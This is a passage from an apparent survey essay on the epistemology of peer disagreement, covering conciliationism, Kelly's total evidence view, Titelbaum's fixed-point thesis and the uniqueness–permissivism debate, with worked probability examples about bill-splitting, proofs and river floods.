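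Setting aside only your conclusion would not be enough. If you calculated that each share came to $42.87 before rounding up, you could reject $45 without assuming that the answer was $43, but you would still be using your own arithmetic to dismiss your friend's. If you set aside everything that supports your belief, however, you would have nothing left with which to judge her. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. If your friend accepts $42.87 and still says $45, you may use that figure against her. He admits that this leaves some cases unclear, including those where you don't know which steps the other person accepts.

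His other argument is that almost everyone needs a principle of this kind, including most opponents of conciliationism. Given the total on the check, a correct calculation proves that the share is $43. No further evidence can weaken a proof, so if you gave the calculation full weight, you would have no reason to doubt it even after learning that your friend got a different answer, that you often slip up in mental arithmetic, or that you had eaten magic mushrooms an hour ago. But these things should obviously make you less confident. You therefore have to set aside at least some of your reasoning while you judge whether it was sound.

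Independence doesn't specify how much to change your mind after you make your independent assessment. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who tells you that most people are deluded and that Elvis has explained it all to him through a waffle. He disputes so many of your beliefs that you have almost nothing neutral left with which to show that you are saner. If you had to move towards the view of anyone you couldn't independently show to be less reliable, you would have to move towards his. Christensen proposes instead that you move towards another person's view to the extent that you have good independent reason to think they are as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. You have plenty of such reason with a friend who has split many checks with you, but almost none with the man in the hat.

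### Kelly's charge that Independence discards evidence

Kelly objects that the equal weight view lets people's opinions swamp the evidence they are based on. In his first example, two peers share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2, but one arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and Kelly finds it implausible that both should have to move equally far when only one made a mistake. In his second example, the evidence again supports 0.2, but the peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.8, and Kelly doubts that just comparing two bad judgments could make such a high credence reasonable.

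Christensen agrees that 0.8 is unreasonable. But he says that conciliationism only explains how to respond to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement. The pair may have responded properly to the disagreement and still have misjudged everything else. Jack, similarly, has no reason to believe there is an intruder downstairs, but given that he believes it, it is sensible for him to look. The original evidence still counts against both peers.

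After they talk, Right and Wrong both have the original evidence and know that Right reached 0.2 and Wrong reached 0.8. Kelly's next question is how one can be more reasonable than the other if they have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5. Christensen answers that the same fact can matter differently to different people. The pilot Aisha's altitude, for example, gave her a reason to doubt her fuel calculation but gave a colleague on the ground none. Similarly, Right can use Wrong's opinion to check her own reasoning, but she can't use her own opinion to check itself. So Wrong's opinion should move her from 0.2 to 0.5. An onlooker who judged the evidence correctly would have one peer agreeing and one disagreeing, and should end up below 0.5.

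This answers the charge that Independence discards the evidence, but it has an odd consequence. The original evidence and Right's opinion both support 0.2, so Wrong's credence should apparently be 0.2. Right, who made no mistake, should end up at 0.5, further from what the original evidence supports. Christensen can say that Right was unlucky to get misleading evidence. Anyone who thinks correct reasoning should count for more than this will prefer Kelly's total evidence view, on which Right should stay below 0.5.

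### Extreme confidence and personal information

Jennifer Lackey argues against Independence with cases in which a person is justifiably extremely confident. Christensen gives a version in which you work out your share of the bill on paper, check it, and repeat the calculation several times on a well-tested calculator. You get $43 every time. Your friend appears to have been just as careful, but she announces $45. Most people think you should barely lower your confidence, and would suspect something strange was going on with her. Lackey concludes that you may sometimes demote a peer because of the disagreement itself, and that conciliationists should drop Independence.

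Lackey's own account of why you may stand firm relies on what she calls personal information. You know that you aren't drunk or exhausted and that you were paying attention, but you can't be nearly so sure of these things about your friend. Christensen adds that you know you aren't joking. Lackey thinks this information can break the tie between you when your original confidence was very high and well justified. In the ordinary restaurant case, you have the same information about yourself, but you should still lose a lot of confidence.

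Christensen accepts most of this and argues that it is compatible with Independence. People often make slips in mental arithmetic without noticing, so a slip by one of you is by far the most likely explanation for the ordinary disagreement, and you can't use personal information to work out whose slip it was. Repeated checking all but rules out ordinary slips. The remaining explanations are strange ones, and you can rule out many of them for yourself but not for your friend.

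Suppose that you and your friend each have a 2 percent chance of a slip in mental arithmetic. There is also a 0.1 percent chance that your friend is joking, drunk or otherwise unreliable, and a 0.01 percent chance that something similar is wrong with you. If we ignore the tiny chance that both of you have gone wrong, you should be about 51 percent confident that you are the one who is right. If careful checking cuts the chance of a slip to one in a million for each of you and the other figures stay the same, you should be about 91 percent confident.

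None of these figures depends on your answer, and you could have worked them out before the check came. Christensen therefore thinks you can stand firm here without begging the question. His explanation also implies, as a simple appeal to high confidence does not, that the more you can rule out jokes, drink and inattention on your friend's part, the more her answer should worry you. It does little to help people who want to stand firm about politics or philosophy, where reasonable people disagree all the time and their disagreement needs no strange explanation.

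### Lord's counterexamples

In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord (2013) argues that replies like this miss the point, because you often don't need independent grounds for dismissing someone, even if you can find them. Suppose you have moved into a flat where mail keeps arriving for a previous tenant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You know that she is wrong because you have seen the whole flat and the landlord has told you who lives in it. Lord finds it bizarre that Independence would allow you to discount Priscilla's opinion because you have more evidence than she does, but forbid you to say what that evidence is.

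Christensen's suggestion that you set aside only the disputed steps may handle this case. Priscilla doesn't know what you have seen in the flat or what the landlord said, so she doesn't dispute it. Lord considers restricting Independence to people who share the same evidence, and then to peers. He objects that the version for peers no longer explains everything Independence was supposed to explain. A student who dismisses his professor's reading of a text because he has reached a different one is also being dogmatic, but that version doesn't cover him because he and his professor aren't peers.

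Lord also thinks that the restricted version is false. Suppose you share a flat with Mark, who signed the same lease, sees the same rooms every day and is generally as good as you at working out who lives where. Mark thinks that Adams lives there. Lord says you can dismiss this at once by pointing to the excellent evidence that Adams doesn't, even if you find out that Mark is in his right mind.

Lord and Christensen disagree mainly about the last claim. It is very hard to imagine a sober, sincere and clear-headed Mark who looks round the same flat each morning and counts an extra tenant. Readers who side with Lord may be assuming, without noticing, that something must be wrong with Mark, which is the explanation Christensen would give. If the case really did rule that out, it would be much more like the prime number case, and it would be far less obvious that you could ignore Mark.

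Lord concludes that conciliationists can't derive their view from a principle like Independence, and that they should try to explain when a person's original reasons are strong enough to justify dismissing someone they had regarded as a peer. He does not claim to have refuted conciliationism.

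## The arguments for keeping one's own view

Lord's flatmate example suggests that some evidence is so good that a peer's disagreement hardly matters. The right-reasons view, which Kelly defended first, goes further. It holds that the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep their view even if the evidence was complicated and the other person was just as careful.

### Counting the same evidence twice

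Kelly never denied that a peer's opinion is evidence of something. If a sensible forecaster studies some data and predicts rain, that is a sign that the data support rain. But as Kelly later summarised his first position, he doubted that her prediction was also a reason to expect rain for someone who already had all the data she was relying on. His main argument was that this would count the data twice. It can be set out in four steps:

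1. What you should believe about a claim depends on the evidence for and against it.
2. A peer's belief is evidence about what your shared evidence supports, not further evidence for or against the claim.
3. If you already have all the shared evidence, treating the peer's belief as a further reason counts that evidence twice.
4. So if your own belief fits the shared evidence, learning that a peer disagrees gives you no reason to change it.

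Double counting is easiest to see with your own opinions. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.5, and you then find evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Your credence should rise to 0.8. If you then treated your own conclusion as further evidence of the same strength, your credence would rise to 0.94. Counting your new conclusion in the same way could take you above 0.98, although you would have learned nothing more about the claim.

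But a second person's judgment of the same evidence can still be a check on the first. If two accountants add up the same receipts, the second total gives no new information about the receipts, but it helps show whether the first accountant added them correctly.

Kelly later rejected his own conclusion because of a similar example. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture and rightly becomes almost certain that it is true. She shows the proof to a colleague she respects, who studies it carefully and declares it unsound. She then consults other colleagues separately, and they all reject it. The proof is sound, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain. He also thinks that the first rejection should already have made her a little less confident. If she could ignore it, she would be just as confident when she consulted the second colleague, and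 could ignore the second rejection for the same reason.

Suppose a mathematician is 99.9 percent confident that her proof is sound, and each of her colleagues independently judges nine proofs out of ten correctly. Her confidence should fall to about 99.1 percent after one colleague rejects the proof, 92.5 percent after two, 58 percent after three and 13 percent after four. The first rejection lowers her confidence so little that she could easily think it had no effect.

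Kelly argues that a person who has correctly judged a proof still can't be certain that she, rather than her colleague, is right about it. If she gave her colleague's verdict no weight, she would be treating this as certain. A reason to doubt that the evidence supports a claim is therefore usually also a reason to doubt the claim.

### Titelbaum's fixed-point argument

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends the right-reasons view on different grounds. He begins with akrasia, which usually means acting against your own judgment, as when someone intends to have another drink while believing it would be irrational. Beliefs can also be akratic, as when someone believes something while thinking it irrational to believe it. Titelbaum's Akratic Principle is that such a combination is never fully rational. From this he derives the Fixed Point Thesis, that mistakes about what rationality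 requires are themselves failures of rationality.

In the simplest case, suppose that rationality requires Christensen to believe, given the restaurant check, that each share is $43. Every fully rational set of attitudes open to him then includes that belief. If one of these sets also included the belief that it is irrational to believe $43, it would be akratic, and so not fully rational. He therefore can't rationally believe that the check makes it irrational to believe $43. Titelbaum's full thesis also covers false beliefs about what is rationally permitted in any situation.

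Titelbaum's claim applies only to truths that a person could know by reasoning alone. If you misread what Frank wrote on a napkin, and so wrongly believe that he wrote down a requirement of rationality, you have made a factual mistake but not necessarily an irrational one. Misreading the total on the check need not be irrational either. But someone who correctly reads the total as $179, and still thinks that it supports a share of $45, has made the kind of mistake Titelbaum means.

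Titelbaum argues that your total evidence about what rationality requires is never misleading. If you judged the evidence correctly, a peer can therefore never give you good enough reason to believe that you misjudged it, so he concludes that you should stand firm.

Titelbaum points out that many philosophers already think rationality requires people to get particular truths of logic right, though such a requirement may seem odd. It would be strange to be more confident that the Yankees will win this year's World Series than that they will play in it. The general rule is that people should be at least as confident of what a claim entails as they are of the claim itself. Every claim entails every logical truth, so the rule also requires people to be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

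Brian Weatherson objects to the starting point with the example of Frances, who correctly believes that it is right to lie to prevent a serious wrong. At university, her brilliant Kantian professors give her much stronger arguments against lying than she can give for it. A man with an axe then comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie, even though she should also believe that lying would be wrong. If he is right, akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, is sometimes the right response.

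Titelbaum answers that any reason Frances has to believe her professors is also a reason to do as they recommend. Their testimony may be strong enough that rationality no longer requires her to lie, or whatever makes lying rational may also give her reason to reject their testimony. Either way, she isn't rationally required to lie while believing that she shouldn't.

A conciliationist could use the first possibility in a similar way. If testimony can change what it is rational for Frances to do, a friend's answer can change what it is rational for Christensen to believe about the bill. Once she has said $45, rationality may require him to split his confidence evenly between $43 and $45. If it does, he is not mistaken in thinking so. He will also become unsure whether the total supports $43, but the thesis forbids only false beliefs about such things, not uncertainty. Titelbaum therefore also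 has to show that a peer's opinion does not change what rationality requires to get from the thesis to the right-reasons view.

A more basic objection comes from *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), which starts from the platitude that a belief about any subject can be both rational and mistaken. If this is true of beliefs about rationality, and if akrasia is always irrational, then rationality can make inconsistent demands on the same person. Titelbaum avoids this by exempting beliefs about rationality from the platitude, but that has a serious drawback. For example, if the pilot Aisha's instruments supported her fuel calculation, she could never rationally believe that they didn't, however strong the signs that she was short of oxygen.

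Titelbaum leaves open whether rationality requires people to get only the sufficiently obvious truths right. If it requires only that, his argument supports keeping one's view about an easy sum, but it gives much less support when the evidence is so hard to assess that competent people often get it wrong.

### Giving weight to both the evidence and the opinions

In the total evidence view, Kelly tries to give weight to peers' opinions without giving up the importance of judging the evidence correctly. When two peers reach credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in a claim from evidence that supports 0.2, Kelly accepts that the peer at 0.2 should become somewhat more confident after hearing the other's opinion. But he thinks the peer at 0.8 should move much further, because that peer should have been at 0.2 before they met.

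Kelly compares the two peers with someone who has never seen the evidence and knows only that two equally well-informed people arrived at credences of 0.2 and 0.8. For her, 0.5 is a sensible credence. It might also be sensible for the peers if they later forgot the evidence and remembered only their conclusions. Kelly objects that the equal weight view treats people who still have the evidence as if they had lost it.

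Kelly has a similar complaint about the peers who reach credences of 0.7 and 0.9 from evidence that supports a much lower figure (0.3 in his version). If they explained their reasoning, each would only repeat the weak considerations that both had already overestimated.

He also asks what the equal weight view implies about someone who hasn't met any peers yet. If three people should average their three opinions, and two people their two, then someone who knows only her own opinion should apparently just keep it. If she had formed a credence of 0.7, she would be required to have 0.7, and if she had carelessly settled on 0.8, she would be required to have 0.8, so she could never misjudge the evidence.

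Conciliationists needn't accept this. Christensen's point that people can't use their own opinion to check itself applies here too, so until a person meets a peer, the evidence determines what she should believe. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues more broadly that giving equal weight is a way of following your total evidence. It defends this fully for someone who judged the original evidence correctly, but only tentatively for someone who misjudged it.

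Kelly imagines that he has built a weather machine. When it enters a certain state, it rains the next day 70 percent of the time, and he and his peers are about as reliable as the machine. He thinks that the equal weight view would let enough contrary data outweigh the machine's state, but never a peer's forecast, although both are connected to the weather in much the same way. One difference is that the peer has already looked at the contrary data. If she has seen the pressure readings, her forecast takes them into account, while the machine may not measure pressure at all. So it can make sense to let the readings outweigh the machine's state but not her forecast.

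### How much the opinions should count

On the total evidence view, the peers at 0.2 and 0.8 should adopt the same credence, because both now have the original evidence and the two opinions. Kelly doesn't give a formula, but expects the right credence to lie between what the original evidence supported and 0.5. If the right credence is 0.3, the peer who correctly judged the original evidence to support 0.2 moves by 0.1, and the other moves by 0.5.

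If the two opinions cancel out, both people are left at 0.2, which brings back the right-reasons view. Kelly replies that after the opinions are in, a larger share of the total evidence supports being undecided. This is not convincing as it stands. If the evidence puts the odds at 4 to 1 against a claim, and one independent report triples the odds in its favour, a second that cuts them to a third returns them to 4 to 1 against. The case of the mathematician supports Kelly's position better, because her colleague's verdict is a reason to doubt her reading of the proof, and nothing cancels that reason out.

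Kelly thinks that peers' opinions count for more as the number of independent peers grows. In his most extreme case, infinitely many peers separately examine a finite body of evidence, and for every one who accepts the claim there is another who rejects it. He thinks they should all suspend judgment, whatever the evidence supports. Similarly, if many reliable people independently commit the same fallacy, it can become reasonable for them to believe the conclusion once they learn that they agree, although none has a good argument for it. Kelly's objection to two overconfident people reassuring each other therefore doesn't apply to a sufficiently large and independent group.

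Most real crowds are much less independent. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it, and he couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that when students believe something because their teacher does, their opinions add nothing to the teacher's. If the mathematician's second, third and fourth colleagues had only repeated what the first one told them, her confidence should have stayed at about 99 percent instead of falling to 13.

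Kelly credits Hartry Field with pointing out that if you know two people will always respond to evidence in the same way, you should count their agreement as one piece of evidence, even if they have never met and neither has influenced the other.

The original evidence can also outweigh the opinions. If your friend says each share of the dinner bill is $450, and this is more than the whole bill, you can dismiss her answer. Elga's rule also allows this, but Kelly's explanation is simpler. The printed total is part of your evidence, and it rules out $450.

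The view is less clear about ordinary sums. Kelly imagines two people adding ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone calls them out. One gets 5,863 and the other 5,883, and neither remembers the individual numbers. Kelly thinks they should split the difference, because the two answers are now all the evidence they have. If they went through the written list together and still disagreed, he thinks the one who had added correctly could stay fairly confident. But he admits it is unclear what counts as evidence in mathematics, so it is also unclear how his view applies to many disputes over calculations. His view gives no definite answer in the restaurant case, where everyone can still see the check.

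Kelly can explain close horse races more easily. The spectators begin with different evidence, because each has only how the finish looked to them. Once they have told each other what they saw, their combined evidence favours neither horse, so such cases don't support the equal weight view over his own.

### Whether being right gives you an advantage

Kelly rejects the main objection to giving the original evidence any weight, which is that neither peer can tell who judged it correctly. He argues that if you believe something because you recognise that the evidence supports it, you are also justified in thinking that it does. Your peer can't have recognised that the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion, because it doesn't. At most, he mistakenly thinks that it does. So the person who judged correctly will usually have better grounds for thinking that she did.

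A defender of equal weight would have to say that correctly recognising what the evidence supports gives you no more justification than being wrong about it but equally sure. Kelly doubts this and says that nobody has argued for it. He accepts that good and bad reasoning may feel exactly the same, but denies that they therefore deserve equal confidence.

Kelly is right that similar feelings don't make two pieces of reasoning equally good. It is doubtful, though, that recognising what the evidence supports gives you the same advantage after a peer has disagreed. The mathematician recognised that her proof was sound, but Kelly himself thinks that her colleagues' verdicts made it unreasonable for her to stay sure. Whatever advantage she had at first clearly weakens as people disagree with her, and Kelly gives no general way to work out how much remains after the first disagreement.

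### Whether people can treat themselves as instruments

Enoch (2010), in *Not Just a Truthometer*, gives a defence of self-trust that does not depend on who judged the evidence correctly. He argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves merely as devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth, and he thinks this picture of ourselves is the main motivation for the equal weight view. If Christensen and his friend were just two calculators showing different numbers, favouring either would be arbitrary. But Christensen has to decide what to think, not only read off his own answer.

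Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, reconstructs the argument using a disagreement over chocolate mousse. Lee thinks that the mousse is made with Guanaja, a particular dark chocolate. Solomon, whom he regards as an equally good judge, thinks that it is Caraïbe. The argument goes as follows:

1. I can't avoid relying on my own point of view when I assess how reliable Solomon is.
2. A significant part of my evidence about his reliability is therefore his track record as I see it.
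3. By my lights he is wrong about the mousse, which counts against him.
4. So unless I have some special reason to doubt myself, such as being drunk, I should now trust myself more than I trust him.

One objection is that Solomon can say the same about Lee, which would put them back on equal terms. According to Lee, Enoch answers that the reason for trusting Solomon less is that he believes the mousse isn't Guanaja when it is, not that the two of them disagree, which would count equally against both. Enoch accepts that this begs the question against Solomon, but thinks we have to reason this way to some extent to avoid radical scepticism.

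Fabienne Peter objects that I could demote Solomon on these grounds only if I could rule out having made the mistake myself. Lee agrees. He suggests on Enoch's behalf that trusting myself more might be rational from my own point of view, even if it would not be for an onlooker who hadn't tasted the mousse. But even from my own point of view, I know that I make mistakes about chocolate and Solomon thinks I have made one now. Lee concludes that the argument works only in rare and unrealistic cases, such as when a person has no idea that they are fallible.

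A track record "as I see it" could never show that Solomon was better than me. Suppose we taste 100 mousses and agree about 80 of them. If I mark both our answers against my own, he gets 80 and I get 100. If he marks them against his, the scores are reversed. More tastings wouldn't help, but reading the labels might. I would still have to read them with my own eyes, so I can't escape my own point of view, but that doesn't mean I have to rely on the particular judgment that Solomon disputes.

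Ralph Wedgwood defends a similar asymmetry about intuitions, especially moral ones. He argues that it is rational to have a basic trust in your own intuitions without first establishing that they are reliable. Your intuitions can guide your beliefs directly, but other people's can influence you only through your beliefs about what they think. This is a good reason to start from your own intuitions, but it does not show that they are more accurate than a peer's. Once you have good reason to think that her moral intuitions are as reliable as yours, learning of hers indirectly gives you little reason to discount them.

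Enoch thinks the right response to peer disagreement depends on how well justified your background beliefs are, including your beliefs about who would probably be right if you disagreed. He therefore doesn't claim that you may always keep your own view, and he doubts that philosophers can say much about peer disagreement in general.

### Advice for someone who has misjudged the evidence

All of these positions have to deal with the person who misjudged the evidence but feels as sure as the person who didn't. On the right-reasons view, he should adopt his peer's conclusion. But he thinks he judged correctly, so if he tries to follow the view, he will keep his own conclusion. On the total evidence view, he should move most of the way toward his peer's conclusion, but he will probably move only a little, believing that his peer should move further. Enoch's argument, as Lee reconstructs it, does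 not even imply that he should move further than his peer, because he too believes the other person is wrong.

We can estimate how much this matters by imagining two peers who disagree on many yes-or-no questions. Each is always 90 percent confident in their own answer and is right half the time. Suppose that whoever judged the evidence correctly also has the right answer, and that on the total evidence view both should end up 70 percent confident in that answer. Each peer's penalty is the square of the difference between their credence in an answer and its truth value, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The average penalties are as follows, where lower is better:

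| View | If both people follow it correctly | If each always assumes that they judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Total evidence | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Equal weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The right-reasons view does best if people can follow it and worst if they can't. The equal weight view gives the same result either way because peers can apply it without knowing which of them judged the evidence correctly.

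Defenders of the other views can reply that a rule may be correct even if people can't always tell whether they are following it. Nearly everyone agrees that beliefs should fit the evidence, although people who misjudge the evidence will think their beliefs fit it. As Kelly puts it, there is no warning bell when we go wrong. He doubts that any plausible account of justified belief avoids this problem. The equal weight view doesn't avoid it entirely, since people can be wrong about who their peers are.

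Kelly also warns against assuming that good evidence must be able to persuade the other person. A determined sceptic might refuse to accept that anything is evidence for anything else. Offering him evidence would be pointless, but we would still have plenty. Likewise, a person who judged correctly may be entitled to her belief even if she can't convince her peer.

This is a good defence of right reasons as a standard for judging beliefs. Titelbaum says he is assessing whether a set of attitudes has any rational flaw, not telling people what to do or whom to blame. But two people who have just discovered that they disagree want to know what to do next, and "keep your view if you judged the evidence correctly" doesn't help them if both are convinced they did. If they tended to be surer when they were right than when they were wrong, they could give more weight to whoever was surer. Elga's version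 of the equal weight view already allows this.

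## Whether the same evidence can support different probabilities

The advice to keep your view if you judged the evidence correctly assumes there is only one correct judgment. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. Permissivism is the opposing view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one credence. If permissivists are right, two peers can disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

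Kelly describes a case in which two people have the same evidence, but one has a credence of 0.7 in a hypothesis and the other has a slightly lower one. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and each person has known all along that someone could reasonably hold the other's. The equal weight view requires both people to change their credences when they meet, and Kelly can't see why they should. He thinks defenders of the view would do best to deny that such a case is possible, which means accepting uniqueness.

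Uniqueness is harder to accept the more finely we measure confidence. Many people would agree that the same evidence can't justify both believing that a defendant is guilty and believing that he is innocent. But uniqueness also implies that if 0.7 is the rational credence in his guilt, a juror at 0.69 is slightly irrational. Kelly doubts uniqueness even for plain belief. Suppose the evidence is only just strong enough to justify believing that it will rain tomorrow. A slightly more cautious person with the same evidence doesn't believe it, but would if the evidence were any stronger. Kelly doubts that she is less reasonable than someone who does believe it.

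Permissivists may be claiming either that different people can rationally have different credences on the same evidence, or that a single person can have several rational credences to choose from. Many Bayesians accept the first claim and reject the second. They think rational people start from a prior, the credence they have before taking in a given body of evidence, and update it as the evidence comes in. Two people with different priors will usually reach different credences from the same evidence, but each person's prior and evidence together allow only one rational credence.

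For a Bayesian, uniqueness means that only one set of priors is rational. This is a stronger condition than the shared prior that Robert Aumann's agreement theorem assumes. Orthodox Bayesians allow any priors that obey the laws of probability. According to Kelly, even the stricter Bayesians, who impose further conditions, typically deny that only one prior is rational.

### A river that has not flooded

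Suppose a river has not flooded a town in 80 years of records, and two engineers want to know the probability that it will flood next year. Both assume that the chance of a flood is the same every year and that one year's weather doesn't affect the next.

The first engineer uses a uniform prior. Before looking at the records, she considers every annual chance from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, so a chance between 0 and 1 percent is as likely as one between 50 and 51 percent. The 80 dry years make the higher values very improbable. The probability of 80 dry years in a row would be 1.7 percent if the annual chance were 5 percent, but 45 percent if it were 1 percent. When she weights each possible chance by how well it explains the records and takes the average, she gets 1/82, or about 1.2 percent.

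The second engineer uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100 percent. Before seeing the records, he thinks there is a 6.4 percent probability that the annual chance is below 1 percent, while his colleague puts this probability at 1 percent. After seeing the records, he estimates the annual chance at 0.5/81, or about 0.6 percent.

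Both answers come from the same formula. After *k* floods in *n* years, the probability of a flood next year is (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + 2*a*), where *a* is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two years to the records, one with a flood and one without, and the Jeffreys prior the same effect as adding one year with half a flood.

A uniform prior, even one meant to express having no idea, gives different probabilities depending on how the unknown quantity is described. The first engineer's prior makes her 99 percent sure that the river floods more than once a century on average. If she had instead spread her confidence evenly over the average number of years between floods, from 1 to 1,000, she would have been only about 10 percent sure. Jeffreys designed his rule to avoid this problem, and it gives equivalent priors whichever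 description a statistician uses. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that anyone who uses a different prior is irrational.

How much the choice matters depends on the records:

| Records | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 24 floods in 80 years | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| 1 flood in 80 years | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| No floods in 80 years | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| No floods in 800 years | 0.12% | 0.06% |

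The engineers nearly agree when there are 24 floods on record. With none, the first engineer's probability is about twice the second's, and it would still be about twice as high after 800 years without a flood. A single flood would reduce that ratio more than another 720 dry years would. If a flood would cost the town $100 million, the expected annual loss with no floods on record is about $1.2 million under the first engineer's prior and $0.6 million under the second's. That difference could decide whether a flood barrier is worth building.

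A third engineer might expect the river to behave like others that flood about once in a thousand years. If she gave that expectation as much weight as 1,000 years of records, she would put the chance at 1/1,080, or about 0.09 percent. A defender of uniqueness would point out that she has evidence about other rivers, and that the three might agree if they shared everything they knew. But they would still have to judge which rivers are similar enough to count. That judgment is harder for events such as a catastrophe caused by AI, which have no comparable record.

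### White's argument from arbitrariness

Defenders of uniqueness can also say that there is a best prior and the engineers haven't found it. In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White argues that permissivism makes our beliefs arbitrary. Kelly considers this the strongest case for uniqueness, although White himself does not fully endorse the thesis.

White mainly attacks an extreme form of permissivism, on which the same evidence can make it rational to believe a claim and equally rational to believe its negation. Suppose a juror knows that the evidence in a trial permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She also has two pills. One would make her believe that he is guilty, and the other would make her believe that he is innocent. White's argument is roughly as follows:

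1. Whichever pill the juror takes, she will end up with a belief that the evidence permits.
2. If she picks a pill at random, she has only an even chance of ending up with a true belief.
3. If weighing the evidence could just as rationally have led her to either belief, it is no better a guide to the truth than picking a pill.
4. It is irrational to keep a belief if you know that you formed it in a way no more likely to reach the truth than picking a pill at random.
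5. So if she knows that the evidence permits both beliefs, she can't rationally hold either of them.

The argument is most convincing against the claim that the same evidence can allow one person several rational beliefs. If the juror could rationally hold either belief, she could apparently believe the defendant guilty in the morning and innocent in the afternoon, without learning anything new. The argument is less convincing against allowing small differences in credence. A pill that set her credence at random between 0.69 and 0.70 would hardly affect her accuracy.

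Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem for the view that the same evidence can permit even slightly different credences. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.6 to 0.8. A person whose credence is 0.8 will rarely know exactly where the range ends, so her credence may be slightly too high. She can be much surer that 0.7 is rational. It seems irrational to stay at 0.8 when she thinks another credence is more likely to be rational, but permissivists say that every credence in the range is rational.

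This objection is most damaging if people pick a number from a range of acceptable answers. The second engineer instead calculated 0.6 percent from his prior, and moving to the middle of the range would mean giving up that prior. He might still worry that his prior is at the edge of the acceptable ones, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

### Different standards for judging evidence

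In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield replies to White by appealing to epistemic standards, roughly a person's ways of getting from evidence to beliefs. Two jurors with different standards can rationally reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. But each thinks her own standards are a good guide to the truth, and by those standards the evidence supports only one verdict. A pill that produced a verdict at random might leave her with the other one, which she regards as probably false, so from her point of view weighing the evidence is better than taking the pill.

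This explains why the juror shouldn't take a pill that changes only her verdict. It helps less if the pill changes her standards too, because afterwards she would trust her new standards just as much. Schoenfield can say that the juror should refuse the pill while she still has her old standards. But people get many of their standards from their upbringing and education, which can seem nearly as arbitrary as a pill.

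A person would have a better reason to keep her standards if they suited her abilities. A doctor with a good memory for past patients might make good diagnoses by comparing new cases with old ones, while a colleague with a poor memory might do better with a checklist. If they swapped methods, both would become less accurate. With each using the best method available to them, the two doctors could still reach different conclusions about the same patient.

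Kelly gives a different reason for permissivism in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014). He draws on William James's point that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about believing truths will believe on weaker evidence than someone who cares more about avoiding errors. This explains differences in all-or-nothing belief well, since two jurors might both have a credence of 0.85 in the defendant's guilt but differ about whether that is enough to believe it. It doesn't explain as easily how one juror could rationally have a credence of 0.85 and another 0.6 on the same evidence.

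In *When Rational Reasoners Differ* (2019), Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec attack the third step of White's argument. They imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but different ways of reasoning about it. For each of a long series of hypotheses, nine people reach the true answer and one reaches the false answer, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. In the long run, each person is right 90 percent of the time.

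Anyone in this room has an excellent reason to rely on her own reasoning rather than a random pill, which would be right only half the time. Yet on every question, someone else with an equally good method and the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion. White could reply that whoever is wrong must have misjudged the evidence, but false conclusions are not always irrational, and all ten methods have the same record. The example at least shows that reasoning can be far more reliable than a pill even if it leads different people to opposite conclusions.

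### Whether permissivists may stand firm

Suppose you are in the room and have just reached an answer, in which you can be 90 percent confident. You then meet one of the other nine, who has reached the opposite answer. One of you must be the odd one out, and it is equally likely to be either of you, so your confidence should fall to 50 percent. You can lower your confidence without thinking that you reasoned badly, because her answer is evidence about whether yours is true.

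So permissivism alone does not entitle people to ignore their peers. The example also weakens the link Kelly sees between equal weight and uniqueness, because a person can have reason to give a peer's answer equal weight without assuming that only one answer was rational. The example doesn't refute Kelly's own case, in which the two credences are very close and nobody has a record of which tends to be more accurate.

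Disagreement can also be a sign of an ordinary mistake, which permissivists have as much reason as anyone to take seriously. Suppose the two engineers each make a slip in one calculation out of ten, independently, and no two slips give the same wrong answer. If they used the same prior and got different results, each should be about 53 percent confident of having made a slip. If they knew they had used different priors, they would have expected different results, so each should stay at 10 percent. If, before comparing results, they thought their priors were equally likely to be the same or different, each should be about 17 percent confident.

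Even when the engineers know that only their priors differ, it isn't obvious that they should keep their original estimates. If the first engineer thinks the Jeffreys prior is just as good a guide as her own, she could give each a weight of one half before looking at the records. The probability of 80 dry years is 1.2 percent on the uniform prior and 6.3 percent on the Jeffreys prior, so the records favour the Jeffreys prior by about 5 to 1. Her estimate for next year would become about 0.72 percent, well below the midpoint of 0.92 percent. But the equal weighting is itself a choice of prior, and someone else could reasonably choose different weights. A permissivist could accept this calculation as one rational response without requiring everyone to make it.

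Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, doubts that permissivism can show that everyone in a philosophical dispute is faultless, though many people find it attractive because it seems to. Philosophers often accuse each other of relying on false premises or bad arguments. Van Inwagen, for instance, could accept that Lewis was rational to disagree with him about free will and still think that Lewis had overlooked something. To keep his own view on permissivist grounds, van Inwagen would need reason to think that they disagreed because they used different but acceptable standards.

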